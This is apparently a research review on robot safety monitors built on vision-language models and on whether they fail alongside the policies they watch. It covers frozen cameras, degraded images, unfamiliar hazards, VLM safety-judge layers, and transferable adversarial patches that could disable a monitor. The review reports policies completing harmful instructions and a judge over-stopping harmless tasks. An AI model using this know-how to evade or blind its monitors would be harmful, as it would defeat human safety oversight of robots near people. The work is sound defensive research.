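A frozen frame is harder for a monitor to detect than a black image, which a simple brightness check would catch. The frozen frame is sharp and well lit, but out of date. If the feed froze before the hand arrived, a monitor on the same feed could describe the image perfectly and still report that the space is clear. The robot's motion would not look wrong at first either. During the first 20 steps (one second) after the wrist camera froze, the policies' commands pointed in almost exactly the same direction as with a live image. By steps 50 to 79, the directions were unrelated. A timestamp or frame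 counter would be a better safeguard against this fault than any vision model, provided the camera attaches it before the point where the feed can freeze.

### VLMs with degraded images

Most of the evidence on the models that would serve as monitors comes from questions about pictures. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) built BENCH-C, a test with 849 multiple-choice questions. They degraded each image in 19 ways, including changes in light, blur, noise and weather, at five strengths, and compared 13 VLMs' answers with those they gave for the clean image.

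When the images were degraded, 23% of the models' correct answers became wrong and 10% of their wrong answers became correct. Across all pairs of clean and degraded images, 12.0% of answers went from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right, so average accuracy fell by only 7.2 percentage points. The drop in a monitor's average accuracy can therefore understate how many hazards it stops detecting.

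The models were often confident in their new errors. Sui and colleagues measure the mismatch between a model's confidence and its correctness. If the model is right, the mismatch is 1 minus its confidence, and if it is wrong, the mismatch is the confidence itself. For an answer that degradation turns from right to wrong, the mismatch therefore rises by

$$p_{\text{wrong}} - (1 - p_{\text{right}}),$$

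where $p_{\text{right}}$ is the model's confidence in the right answer before and $p_{\text{wrong}}$ its confidence in the wrong answer after. The average rise was 0.679. Since $p_{\text{right}}$ can't exceed 1, the average confidence in the wrong answers must have been at least 67.9%. These are scores that the model gives to the options, not calibrated probabilities. But an engineer who wanted the robot to stop whenever the monitor was unsure would have to set the threshold well above one half to catch most such errors, and would get more false alarms in return.

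Sui and colleagues also stress that an answer can stay right while its support weakens. In their data, confidence in answers that stayed right under degradation fell by only about two percentage points on average. That average can hide larger drops on particular images, and even a small drop could push a monitor across its threshold if it was already close. Still, most of the damage came from answers that changed.

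These percentages don't estimate how often a kitchen monitor would fail, because Sui and colleagues selected questions on which three small VLMs changed their answers under degradation, and the selection favoured web pages, maps and charts. They also didn't test mixtures of degradations or real camera faults.

### Which conditions harm both

| Condition | Effect on policies | Effect on VLMs |
|---|---|---|
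| Changed light or shadow | OpenVLA falls from 76.5% to 4.4% (Fei and colleagues); $\pi_{0.5}$ keeps 77% of its success (Chen and colleagues) | Lowers the reliability of answers that were right (Sui and colleagues) |
| Blur | $\pi_{0.5}$ keeps about 34% of its success (Chen and colleagues) | The most damaging group of degradations for answers that were right (Sui and colleagues) |
| Sensor noise | OpenVLA falls from 76.5% to 19.3% (Fei and colleagues) | Lowers the reliability of answers that were right (Sui and colleagues) |
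| Part of the image covered | Policies keep 33% of their success on average (Chen and colleagues) | Not part of BENCH-C |
| One camera black | 29% success for $\pi_{0.5}$, 52% for GR00T, third-person camera (Suh and colleagues) | No current evidence from that camera |
| One camera frozen | Below 10% success for both, third-person camera (Suh and colleagues) | No current evidence from that camera |

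Blur, noise and changes in light harm both kinds of model in direct tests, with the strongest evidence for blur. No experiment is needed to show that a black or frozen camera harms a monitor on the same feed, because the monitor lacks the evidence it needs. The remaining gap is partial occlusion, which is very damaging to policies but which BENCH-C provides no information about.

The table doesn't show that a policy and a monitor would fail on the same frames. Suppose dim light lowers the accuracy of both from 95% to 70% on 100 frames that each contain a hazard, so each now errs on 30 frames. With these same averages, the monitor could catch none of the policy's errors if both fail on the same 30 frames, or all of them if the two sets don't overlap.

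Averages prove some overlap only when the error rates are high enough to add up to more than 1. If the policy errs with probability $p$ and the monitor with probability $q$, then

$$P(\text{both}) \ge p + q - 1.$$

If near-darkness made the policy err on 90% of hazardous frames and the monitor on 60%, both would have to fail together on at least 50% of those frames, and the monitor would miss at least 56% of the policy's errors. At error rates of 30% each, as in the dim-light example, the rates alone would not require any overlap.

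VLMs with similar average losses in accuracy can behave differently. In BENCH-C, Idefics3 lost 9.4 percentage points of accuracy and DeepSeek-VL2 lost 8.9, but Idefics3 changed its answer for 29% of the degraded images and DeepSeek-VL2 for 20%, so some of the changes must have been on different images. The policy benchmarks are even harder to compare with these figures because they score whole episodes. A policy might fail its task because of one bad grasp, while the monitor's errors occurred elsewhere in the episode or didn't concern anything dangerous.

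### Detecting that an image is bad

A monitor might not need to find a hand in the dark if it can tell that the image is too dark to rely on, which is much easier. In *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to recognise six conditions, including altered lighting, blur and fog, from the output of a frozen SigLIP encoder. It identified whether a condition was present with more than 99% accuracy. SigLIP is also one of OpenVLA's two encoders, so a monitor that uses an encoder related to the policy's can detect that an image is dark even if it can't detect the objects hidden by the darkness.

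The accuracy applies to conditions in the training data. When Sobolewski and colleagues left one condition out and treated it as new, they used a measure of how unusual each image was to distinguish that condition from the familiar ones, with an average AUROC of 0.88. The measure would be useful as a warning, but it would miss some unfamiliar images or stop the robot on some ordinary ones.

A robot that stopped for every visible disturbance would also stop too often, because many disturbances do no harm. The study therefore asks how much the risk of failure would fall if someone removed one condition and left the others in place. If $r(c)$ is the risk under the set of conditions $c$, and $c^{\setminus k}$ is the same set without condition $k$, the answer is

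$$\Delta_k = r(c) - r(c^{\setminus k}).$$

Sobolewski and colleagues measured these effects on a real robot arm running a version of $\pi_{0.5}$, with 25 episodes per condition. They also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier VLM from OpenAI, to score how responsible each condition was.

| Condition | Measured rise in failure risk | GPT-5.6 Sol's score |
|---|---|---|
| Near-darkness | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Fog | 0.56 | 0.70 |
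| Blur | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Extra object on the table | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The VLM ranked the four conditions correctly but greatly overestimated the harmless object's effect. In simulation, the trained network's error was about a third of the frontier VLMs' when several conditions occurred together. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since the network was trained on many of the policy's own failures and the VLMs were given only a few example images. It still shows that a model can recognise a disturbance without accurately predicting its effect on a particular policy.

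One condition can also hide the effect of another. When OpenVLA faced both altered lighting and a changed viewpoint, the network predicted that correcting the light alone would lower the risk by 0.04, correcting the viewpoint alone by 0.19, and correcting both by 0.86, close to the measured 0.85. An operator who turned on a lamp and saw no improvement might wrongly conclude that the lighting didn't matter.

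The same network also predicted whether OpenVLA would fail, which makes it one of the few failure detectors with published results under altered lighting. From a single frame, it separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93 in disturbed episodes and 0.49 to 0.72 in undisturbed ones. A lookup table of the average failure rate for each combination of conditions scored 0.86 on the disturbed episodes, which means much of the network's success came from recognising the condition. Trials with part of the image covered raised a similar doubt about Mahato and Ren's probe, which reads OpenVLA's activations. Neither study measured how often a detector misses a hazard that the policy has misperceived.

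Uncertainty scores have a related weakness. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), mild image noise raised some of the scores without any observed drop in the policy's success. Still, disturbances that were easier to detect tended to reduce success more, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79.

The more serious limitation in the kitchen is that the dangerous image may not be degraded. A shaded counter is normal, and a pan always hides the surface directly beneath it, so a detector of bad images is unlikely to flag either. For those cases the robot would need a rule about what it must be able to see, such as not lowering the pan unless the whole landing area was visible a moment earlier.

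### Repairing the image

Engineers can also try to clean the image before it reaches the policy. Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, trained a network to restore damaged frames and placed it in front of two unmodified policies. With black lines across half of the image, the network raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s success on LIBERO-10 from 2% to 87%, nearly its normal 90%. With a black square over the centre, success rose from 65% to 89%. The network adds 10 to 50 milliseconds per frame.

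The benefits were uneven. Under random noise, restoration lowered $\pi_{0.5}$'s success from 87% to 79%. It lowered the success of a smaller policy, SmolVLA, even on clean images, from 43% to 33% on LIBERO-10. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest switching restoration on only when something detects damage, which would bring back the problem of deciding what counts as damage.

Filling in the black square could hide a hazard from a monitor. The pixels under the square contain no information about the scene, so the network fills them in using the rest of the image and its training. It was trained on one successful run of each of the ten tasks, which gave it a good basis for predicting what belonged in the centre of those scenes. In the kitchen, it would fill a covered patch of counter with more counter, so if a hand were there, the restored image would show an empty surface.

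Restoration could also erase a hand that is still faintly visible. Training penalises the average pixel difference between the restored and original images, and rewards results that look realistic. A hand of 42 by 28 pixels fills about 2% of a 224-by-224 frame, so removing it would add little to the penalty. If the training data contained no hands, the network would never be penalised for removing one.

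If only the policy reads the restored image, the monitor can still detect the black square and stop the robot. If both read it, the restoration network becomes a new common cause of failure, because it can give the two models the same false picture even when their encoders are unrelated. It also removes the visible damage that might have raised an alarm. Engineers who use restoration should therefore send the monitor the original frame and a record of the areas the network filled in, and stop the arm if a filled-in area lies under the pan.

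Suh and colleagues made a repair inside the policy by replacing the vectors from a faulty camera with average vectors from normal training images. With the third-person camera black, this raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate from 22.7% to 64.7%, but it also raised the share of episodes in which the policy disturbed a bystander object from 6.7% to 13.3%. They suspect that the policy treated the average as a valid view and moved more freely. A monitor that reads the policy's activations would also depend on the substituted vectors.

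## What happens when an object or a hazard is unfamiliar?

Both models can fail to recognise a danger even in good light and with a clear view of the counter. An object or hazard can be unfamiliar in several ways, and each can cause a monitor to miss the danger for a different reason.

Suppose the counter holds an object that neither model recognises, such as a flat drone battery pack, which could catch fire under a hot pan. If both encoders represent the pack much as they represent a cork mat, the policy lowers the pan onto it. The monitor mislabels the pack as a mat and approves, because a mat is a good place for a hot pan. A smaller unknown object might affect the vectors so little that the monitor's description omits it.

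A familiar object can also appear in an unusual form, such as a child's hand in a mitten shaped like a dinosaur. Both models may represent the hand as a toy, even after learning from thousands of images of hands. A shared encoder is a particular concern because it determines, for both models, which known things an odd shape resembles. The CLIP-blind pairs show that an encoder can give nearly the same representation to pictures that people easily tell apart.

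In the third case, every object is familiar and only the combination is dangerous. A can of cooking spray may burst if the robot puts a hot pan against it. The monitor could correctly identify the pan and the can but still approve the motion, which would be a misjudgement. An object's state can also make an action dangerous, even when the object is labelled correctly. *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 household actions, pairs safe and unsafe versions of the same action, such as wiping a stove burner when it is off and when it is on.

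A monitor doesn't always have to identify an object correctly. If it is checking whether the space under the pan is clear, it only has to detect that something is there, so it would still stop the robot if it mistook a battery pack for a toy. Correct identification matters once the robot is allowed to put pans on some objects but not others.

### Semantic anomalies

Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, introduced a monitor for dangerous or confusing *semantic anomalies*, which are unusual combinations of things that are each familiar on their own. Their examples came from Tesla cars, which had reacted to unlit traffic lights on the back of a truck and to pictures of stop signs on billboards. The cars had detected real traffic lights, but the lights weren't controlling any traffic.

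The monitor works in two steps. An object detector called OWL-ViT turns the camera image into a list of objects with short descriptions of where they are. A language model then assesses whether anything on the list could cause an error. The researchers tested the monitor in a driving simulator, where every anomaly made the simulated car stop somewhere unsafe, such as the middle of an intersection. The monitor caught 46 of 50 anomalies. It also raised false alarms on 22% of normal observations, and on 46% of observations from ordinary encounters with traffic lights.

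When the researchers replaced the detector's list with correct descriptions from the simulator, the monitor caught all 50 anomalies and false alarms fell to 8%. The language model could therefore recognise each danger, and the four misses came from errors in the detector's list.

A separate test measured how well the language-model monitor caught an object detector's mistakes on an ordinary road. The monitor raised a warning in 9% of cases with a mistake and 42% of cases without one, which is worse than guessing. SCOD, a method that estimates the detector's uncertainty, caught 80% of the mistakes with a false-alarm rate of 46%. On the semantic anomalies, however, the monitor caught 92% and SCOD caught 30%.

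These results suggest that a language model working from labels is good at finding dangerous combinations but very poor at finding wrong labels. If the kitchen monitor's list contains "pan" and "cork mat", reasoning about the list can't reveal the battery pack. A modern VLM processes the image directly instead of relying on a fixed list, but it still depends on its encoder.

Newer systems also explicitly identify hazardous combinations of objects. In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026), a VLM first decides whether to reject the task because it could cause irreversible harm. If it accepts the task, it names pairs of objects that are hazardous together and the spatial relations to avoid. The system then locates the objects with a depth camera and steers the arm around the dangerous region. It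 could keep the pan away from the cooking spray, but if the VLM mistook a battery pack for a mat, the system would have no basis for marking a dangerous region around it.

### HazardArena

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether policies respond to dangerous combinations at all. It uses matched pairs of simulated household scenes. The safe and unsafe versions have the same layout and require the same movement, but differ in which object goes where. For example, the robot might put a power bank on a tray in the safe version and on a stovetop in the unsafe one. The paper's inventory lists 51 unsafe scenarios in seven categories, although its abstract counts 40 tasks.

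The main tests used six tasks. In the unsafe versions, the robot has to push a metal utensil into a power socket, drop a pill or battery into a drinking glass, put something harmful in a dog's bowl, pour water on electronics, throw away valuables, or put an egg in a microwave. Chen, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned four policies on 600 demonstrations of the safe versions, 100 per task, with no unsafe instructions. They planned 150 unsafe episodes per task.

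A policy can fail at a harmful task without refusing it, for example by dropping the utensil on the way to the socket. The researchers therefore recorded three stages. An *attempt* begins when the gripper comes within 10 cm of the relevant object. A *commit* occurs when the objects reach the position just before the irreversible effect, for example when the water vessel is above the laptop. *Success* on an unsafe task means the robot has completed the harmful action.

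The table gives unweighted averages over the six tasks, calculated from the published results. "Early" and "final" refer to two checkpoints from the same training run.

| Policy | Safe tasks completed, early to final | Unsafe tasks completed, early to final | Unsafe tasks attempted, final | Unsafe tasks committed, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | 3% to 31% | 1% to 26% | 77% | 52% |
| NORA | 4% to 25% | 3% to 19% | 66% | 42% |
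| VLA-Adapter | 4% to 23% | 2% to 19% | 69% | 38% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0% to 7% | 0% to 5% | 42% | 11% |

All four policies completed harmful tasks more often as they got better at the safe ones. Completion rates alone understate the danger, since every policy reached the commit stage, just short of causing harm, about twice as often as it completed the harmful task. On the socket task, NORA completed the harmful action slightly less often than VLA-Adapter (34% against 37%) but committed to it more often (62% against 48%).

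$\pi_0$ behaved almost identically in the two versions of the socket task. It attempted the task in 93% of episodes in both versions, committed in 78% of safe episodes and 80% of unsafe ones, and completed 47% and 44% respectively. With 150 episodes, a difference of three percentage points could easily be chance. The gap was larger in the egg task, where $\pi_0$ completed 18% of the safe episodes and 7% of the unsafe ones. An egg may be harder to carry than the object in the safe version, so this gap isn't clear evidence of caution.

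Safe-only training did raise hazardous execution, but the early checkpoints could barely complete any task. Training taught the policies a movement, which they applied to whatever target the instruction gave. In the unsafe versions, the policy is also instructed to perform the harmful act, so one that pushes a fork into a socket may have identified both objects correctly and followed the instruction. *HazardArena* therefore tests the third kind of unfamiliarity, and a high rate of unsafe completion isn't evidence that a policy misperceived the scene.

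### The safety layer

The researchers also placed a safety layer between the policy and the robot. It either passes on the policy's next action or replaces it with a command to hold still, and may also open the gripper. Opening the gripper is reasonable when the robot is moving a fork toward a socket, but it would make the kitchen robot drop a hot pan, so the right way to stop depends on the hazard. The layer acts mainly before the commit stage, because a later intervention can be physically unstable.

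One version of the layer uses handwritten rules, such as one that blocks any attempt to insert a metal tool into a live electrical object. It stopped every hazard the rules covered and left the safe tasks largely unaffected. However, the simulator supplies each object's properties, so this version can't mislabel anything. It is therefore an upper limit for comparison rather than a monitor that anyone could install in a real kitchen.

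The other version uses a VLM as the judge, normally Qwen3-VL-32B. The judge receives the instruction, one camera image, a short description of the planned interaction, such as "pour", and sometimes the names of the objects. It returns a risk score between 0 and 1, a decision to allow or freeze, and a brief reason. On $\pi_0$, the judge reduced harmful completions on several tasks, mostly without interfering with safe ones, but its performance varied greatly between categories.

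The judge was very effective at catching electrical and privacy hazards. It caught no property hazards and consistently let the robot throw a gold ring or an identity card in the bin. It missed a substantial share of food hazards, such as contamination, but made almost no false stops in that category. Fire scenes produced the highest rate of false stops, apparently because a visible flame was enough to trigger one. The judge also stopped harmless tasks too often when they involved a baby.

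### Whether the judge and the policy misread the same scene

The property result shows that the judge missed hazards that $\pi_0$ carried out. To attribute this to a shared blind spot, the study would also have to show that the judge and the policy misperceived the same scene, and that they did so because their vision models are related.

The evidence suggests that the error was not perceptual. The judge received the instruction as text, so it did not need the image to identify that the robot was about to discard a ring. In the published example, it gave the act a risk score of 0.10, and its reason treated throwing away valuables as harmless. The question in the prompt is whether the next step "could cause harm", and the judge may have interpreted harm as bodily injury. Changing the question might fix the problem without changing the encoder, as it did when the Niryo developers asked their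 VLM to count hands instead of judging safety.

The policy's results don't establish a misperception either. $\pi_0$ committed to discarding valuables in 45% of unsafe episodes and completed the act in 25%. It could have done this even if it represented the ring perfectly, because nothing in its training rewarded it for treating a ring differently from rubbish.

The judge would have allowed all of those episodes if its zero catch rate held in them. But this joint failure doesn't require any statistical dependence. If the monitor misses every hazard in a category, then $q = 1$ and the joint-failure formula gives

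$$P(\text{both}) = p \times 1 = p.$$

The covariance is zero because the monitor's result never varies. An unrelated monitor with the same gap would do equally little to stop the robot from discarding valuables.

For the other categories, Chen, Gao and colleagues report the policy's and the judge's errors separately, so their results can't show whether those errors are dependent. They also don't isolate the effect of using related encoders. The judge's encoder and that of $\pi_0$'s close relative $\pi_{0.5}$ both come from the SigLIP family. That connection is worth testing, but a gap in the judge's safety reasoning is a simpler explanation for its mistakes in *HazardArena*. Those mistakes don't show how often a shared encoder makes both models misread an unfamiliar object.

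### Hazards in words, pictures and video

The ASIMOV benchmarks from Google DeepMind help separate knowledge of a danger from the ability to see it. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) released the first version in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, basing it on hospital injury reports and images of undesirable situations. They tested whether written rules, which they call constitutions, improved models' safety judgements. The best combination agreed with the intended answers 84.3% of the time.

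*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which added video and tests of a robot's physical limits. Given a written scene, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. The models did worse at recognising risks in video, with an accuracy gap of 40% for GPT-5, 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and less for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

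The gap suggests that a monitor may encode the fact that a hot pan burns skin and still fail to detect an imminent burn. The written and filmed scenes were different, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure misperception. Human raters also found no realistic injury in 193 of the 287 videos, many of which were potentially confusing. A video-generation model made all the videos, so accuracy on real camera footage could differ.

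In another part of the benchmark, the models received an image and a limit such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and had to point to objects the robot could handle. They pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. An object can thus be familiar and correctly labelled but still dangerous for a particular robot. More reasoning before the answer generally helped. Specific training also helped, as Jindal and colleagues found when they trained one of Google's robotics models on 200 further examples and it then broke the limits less often than any of the major models.

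A monitor would also fail if it recognised the danger too late. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury were off by an average of 0.75 seconds. An arm moving at 25 centimetres a second would travel about 19 centimetres in that time.

Newer models probably do better. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, a blog post by the vendor Labellerr, reports that Google's April 2026 robotics models improved on Gemini 3.0 Flash by 10% on video scenes of injuries and 6% on written ones. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports further gains in July on following physical constraints and detecting nearby people. In its demonstration, the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came close and let it resume only when the area was clear.

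ER 2 assigns tasks to a separate policy rather than moving the robot itself, so its role is close to a monitor's. Google DeepMind's own evaluations (2026) accordingly test whether it refuses unsafe actions by a VLA and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the company tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. That would include a kitchen monitor protecting a hand from a hot pan.

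### When the monitor recognises more than the policy

A separate monitor can also help with unfamiliar objects, because fine-tuning can degrade what a policy inherited from its VLM. After months of training on toys, the policy could mistake the dinosaur mitten for a toy, while a monitor that remains a general VLM could still recognise a hand inside it.

Elhafsi and colleagues give a partial example from a second experiment, in which a policy called CLIPort had to put coloured blocks in bowls. It mistook a spatula with a square purple head for a purple block. The researchers ran 250 episodes with an extra object that resembled the blocks or bowls, and another 250 with one that didn't. Their language-model monitor flagged 86% of the lookalikes and 16% of the other, harmless objects. An autoencoder, which detects images unlike its training data, flagged 51% and 24% respectively.

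However, the monitor received correct descriptions from the simulator, because object detectors worked badly on the simulated images. The experiment therefore shows that the monitor could reason about a likely confusion, but not that it could have recognised the spatula through a camera. Even with correct descriptions, it once missed the risk of confusing a light brown hat with an orange bowl, because it treated the colours as different although they looked similar.

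*HazardArena*, by contrast, shows that a VLM judge can catch dangerous combinations that a policy carries out. In a published example, the judge gave a metal utensil near a power socket a risk score of 1.00 and froze the robot, while $\pi_0$ on its own completed that task in 44% of unsafe episodes. However, the judge had access to the instruction, so the example again does not test its visual recognition.

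A monitor with broad knowledge also has to identify which unusual things are hazardous. *Hazard or Anomaly?* (2026) gives the example of a rescuer who mistakes a red costume for blood and overlooks a real hazard nearby. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) compared three general VLMs in three robotic case studies. Qwen classified situations most reliably, while InternVL was strong at giving early warnings. The study leaves better handling of rare unsafe situations, where broad knowledge would matter most, to future work.

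How much a broadly trained monitor helps depends on which objects the policy gets wrong. Suppose a policy misperceives 100 hazards, of which 80 involve objects the monitor recognises well and 20 involve objects neither model recognises. If the monitor misses 5% of the first group and 70% of the second, it misses $4 + 14 = 18$ hazards, for a conditional miss rate of 18%.

Suppose developers then train the policy on more objects, and it stops making 60 of the 80 errors in the first group. The monitor misses $1 + 14 = 15$ of the remaining 40, so its conditional miss rate rises to about 38%, although neither the monitor nor its encoder has changed. The kitchen is only slightly safer, because even before the extra training, most of the coincident misses came from objects that neither model knew.

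## Can one adversarial patch mislead both?

An *adversarial patch* is a small pattern computed to make a model misread any image containing it. It changes only the pixels it covers, and an attacker can print it. In the kitchen, it might be a sticker on the cupboard door or a patterned mat on the counter, in view of both the policy and the monitor.

In simulation, a patch made on one public model can disrupt robot policies built from that model. The same patch might also make a monitor approve a harmful motion, but none of the studies below ran a monitor alongside the policy.

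### Why one patch might affect several models

*Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker may need access only to a policy's encoder. Earlier attacks needed the weights of the entire policy, and one also needed knowledge of the robot arm. Every later layer depends on the encoder's output, so a large enough change in that output can disturb the robot's motion whatever those layers are. If several developers build on the same public encoder, one patch might disturb all their models.

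Related models represent images similarly. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared the visual features of the policy they used to make their patches with those of a policy they attacked. A single linear map from one set of features to the other explained about 65% of the variation.

A small adversarial patch can also affect how the encoder represents objects elsewhere in the image, because each part's vector takes in information from the others. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *TAPDreamer*, using a public encoder that several world-action models share. With an adversarial patch, 79% of the change in the encoder's output (measured by its squared size) lay outside the area the patch covered, compared with 1.3% for a random patch. The change was nearly the same from scene to scene, with a median cosine similarity of 0.98 between the average change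 on one task and the changes in new scenes.

A sticker on the cupboard could therefore change the vectors for the part of the counter where the hand is. The 79% figure doesn't apply to the encoders in most monitors, because the encoder in this test comes from an image-generation model and is a different kind of encoder from SigLIP and DINOv2.

### Patches made on OpenVLA's ancestor

Pang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could disrupt a policy without access to it. They made patches using Prismatic-7B, the public VLM that OpenVLA is derived from, and then ran OpenVLA on LIBERO's simulated tasks with the patches in view. Each patch covered 5% of the image, at a random position that stayed fixed for the episode. They ran 500 episodes in each of four groups of tasks, and also tested UniVLA, another policy derived from Prismatic-7B.

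| What the image contained | OpenVLA's task success | UniVLA's task success |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 68.75% | 93.08% |
| Plain grey square | 48.15% | 74.35% |
| Random noise | 48.98% | 67.55% |
| Adversarial patch | 33.2% | 45.95% |

The grey and random squares show how much damage comes from just covering part of the image. For OpenVLA, either one lowered success by about 20 percentage points, and the adversarial pattern lowered it by a further 16. A sticker with no adversarial pattern would therefore have caused more than half of the total drop. For UniVLA, random noise lowered success by about 26 points and the adversarial pattern by another 22.

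How much a patch lowers the success rate just by covering part of the image depends heavily on its position. Lu, Yu and colleagues placed a random patch of the same size where it would not hide objects in the scene, and OpenVLA's success rate fell only from 76.5% to 71.7%. The random positions in the earlier study would sometimes have hidden the target object or the gripper, which probably explains much of the larger drop. A study that compares an adversarial patch only with a clean image can't separate the effect of the adversarial pattern from the effect of covering part of the image.

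Compared with random noise, the adversarial pattern reduced OpenVLA's success most on tasks that depend on spatial relations, from 66.2% to 39.0%. On long tasks, success fell from 21.5% to 13.2%. Pang and colleagues attribute the difference to the precise localisation that spatial tasks require. But success on long tasks was already low with random noise, and the proportional drops were similar, at 41% for spatial tasks and 39% for long ones, so this comparison is weak evidence for their explanation.

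An attacker would not need to know the robot's tasks. Patches made with images from BridgeData V2, a collection of real robot recordings, left OpenVLA with 32.9% success on the simulated tasks, almost the same as patches made with LIBERO images. The method did matter, since Pang and colleagues adapted two earlier methods to use only the ancestor and got weaker patches, which left success at 41.5% and 46.2%. The latter is only slightly below the result for random noise.

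OpenVLA's individual actions changed less than these success rates suggest. On the spatial tasks, the published similarity scores imply that the adversarial patch moved the actions only about 12% further from their normal values than random noise did. Small errors can accumulate over an episode, because each action changes the next image. Errors don't accumulate this way when a monitor judges a single frame, so the drop in a policy's task success can't be used to estimate the drop in a monitor's accuracy.

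### Patches made on other models

To test whether ancestry mattered, Pang and colleagues made patches on two further VLMs and tried them on OpenVLA.

| Model used to make the patch | What it has in common with OpenVLA | OpenVLA's task success |
|---|---|---|
| Prismatic-7B | Direct ancestor, with the same encoders and language backbone | 33.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Language backbone, but a CLIP encoder | 43.78% |
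| PaliGemma-3B | Another language backbone, with a SigLIP encoder and no DINOv2 | 48.73% |
| None (random noise) | | 48.98% |

Patches from the true ancestor did far more damage than those from the other two models. Chance could shift an average over 2,000 episodes by a point or two, so the PaliGemma result is indistinguishable from the random-noise result. The LLaVA patches probably have a real but small effect. Pang and colleagues conclude that sharing a language backbone isn't enough for strong transfer.

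However, the comparison doesn't establish that the encoder is responsible, because no patch came from a model with both of OpenVLA's encoders and a different language backbone. PaliGemma and OpenVLA both contain an encoder from the SigLIP family, while LLaVA uses CLIP. If overlap between encoders had determined the result, the PaliGemma patches should have done more damage than the LLaVA ones, but they did less. OpenVLA's DINOv2 encoder may have preserved enough information to compensate, or fine-tuning may have changed OpenVLA's SigLIP encoder too much for the patches to transfer.

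This result is mildly reassuring for a policy and monitor that share only a distant SigLIP ancestor, such as $\pi_{0.5}$ and a monitor built on Kimi-VL. However, it comes from one policy, and the shared ancestry could still cause both to miss the same shaded hand in an ordinary image.

### Why the patches failed on $\pi_{0.5}$

$\pi_{0.5}$ is derived from PaliGemma, but adversarial patches made on PaliGemma hardly affected it. Pang and colleagues put a separate patch in each of its two camera views, yet its success rate was still 93.6%, compared with 96.6% with clean images and 94.6% with random noise.

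The study offers two explanations but did not isolate either one. Training $\pi_{0.5}$ changed a large share of PaliGemma's weights, which may have moved its representation away from the one that the patches disturb. $\pi_{0.5}$ also refines its motion over several steps, a method called *flow matching*, which may smooth out the disturbance before it reaches the robot. Isolating either explanation would require, for example, testing two action stages on the same backbone, or testing versions of $\pi_{0.5}$ whose weights differ from PaliGemma's by different amounts.

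Other results count against both explanations. Using CKA, Shi and colleagues found that visual representations were reorganised more in OpenVLA than in $\pi_{0.5}$, the opposite of what the first explanation predicts. However, CKA could miss a change in the particular weakness that a patch exploits.

Flow matching doesn't generally protect policies from adversarial patches. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a patch on $\pi_0$, which also uses flow matching. In simulation, $\pi_0$'s task success rate was 93% with clean images, 76.25% with a random patch and 24.25% with the adversarial patch. *DRIFT* (2026) describes patches aimed at flow-matching policies, for attackers who have full access to the weights. When Liu and colleagues adapted that method to another policy, the resulting patch cut $\pi_0$'s success rate to 34.75%.

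A simpler possibility is that $\pi_{0.5}$ is robust to patches of any kind. Random noise lowered its success by two points, compared with 20 for OpenVLA, so it may have relied less on any one part of the image. The most damaging patch in the $\pi_{0.5}$ tests, which lowered success to 82.9%, came from OpenVLA rather than PaliGemma, so ancestry was a poor predictor of which patches would harm this policy.

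A robot that pairs $\pi_{0.5}$ with a monitor built on unmodified PaliGemma might still be vulnerable to these patches, even though they failed against $\pi_{0.5}$. The patches were designed to disturb PaliGemma's representation, so they might disable the monitor and leave the policy working. The robot would keep completing its tasks, and nobody would have a reason to suspect a problem until the policy made an ordinary mistake and the monitor failed to catch it.

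### Other transfer results in simulation

| Study | Patch made on | Policy tested | Clean | Random patch | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu, Yu and colleagues | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | 98.25% | No control | 5.75% |
| Lu, Yu and colleagues | OpenVLA | $\pi_0$ | 92% | No control | 86% |
| Lu, Jiang and colleagues | A public encoder | FastWAM | 97.65% | 81.45% | 0% |
| Lu, Jiang and colleagues | The same encoder | DreamWAM, joint version | 97.7% | 86.1% | 1% |
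| Lu, Jiang and colleagues | The same encoder | Motus | 86.62% | 82.4% | 10.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | FastWAM | OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 49.25% |
| Liu and colleagues | FastWAM | $\pi_0$ | 93% | 76.25% | 24.25% |

Transfer was strongest between closely related policies and between policies with the same encoder. The OpenVLA patch nearly disabled a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four groups of tasks. It lowered the success of $\pi_0$, which descends from a different model, by only six points. A random patch could have done as much, but Lu, Yu and colleagues didn't include one in their transfer tests. They label some results "physical" because they made the patch on a version of OpenVLA trained on real-world data, but they measured those success rates in a simulator.

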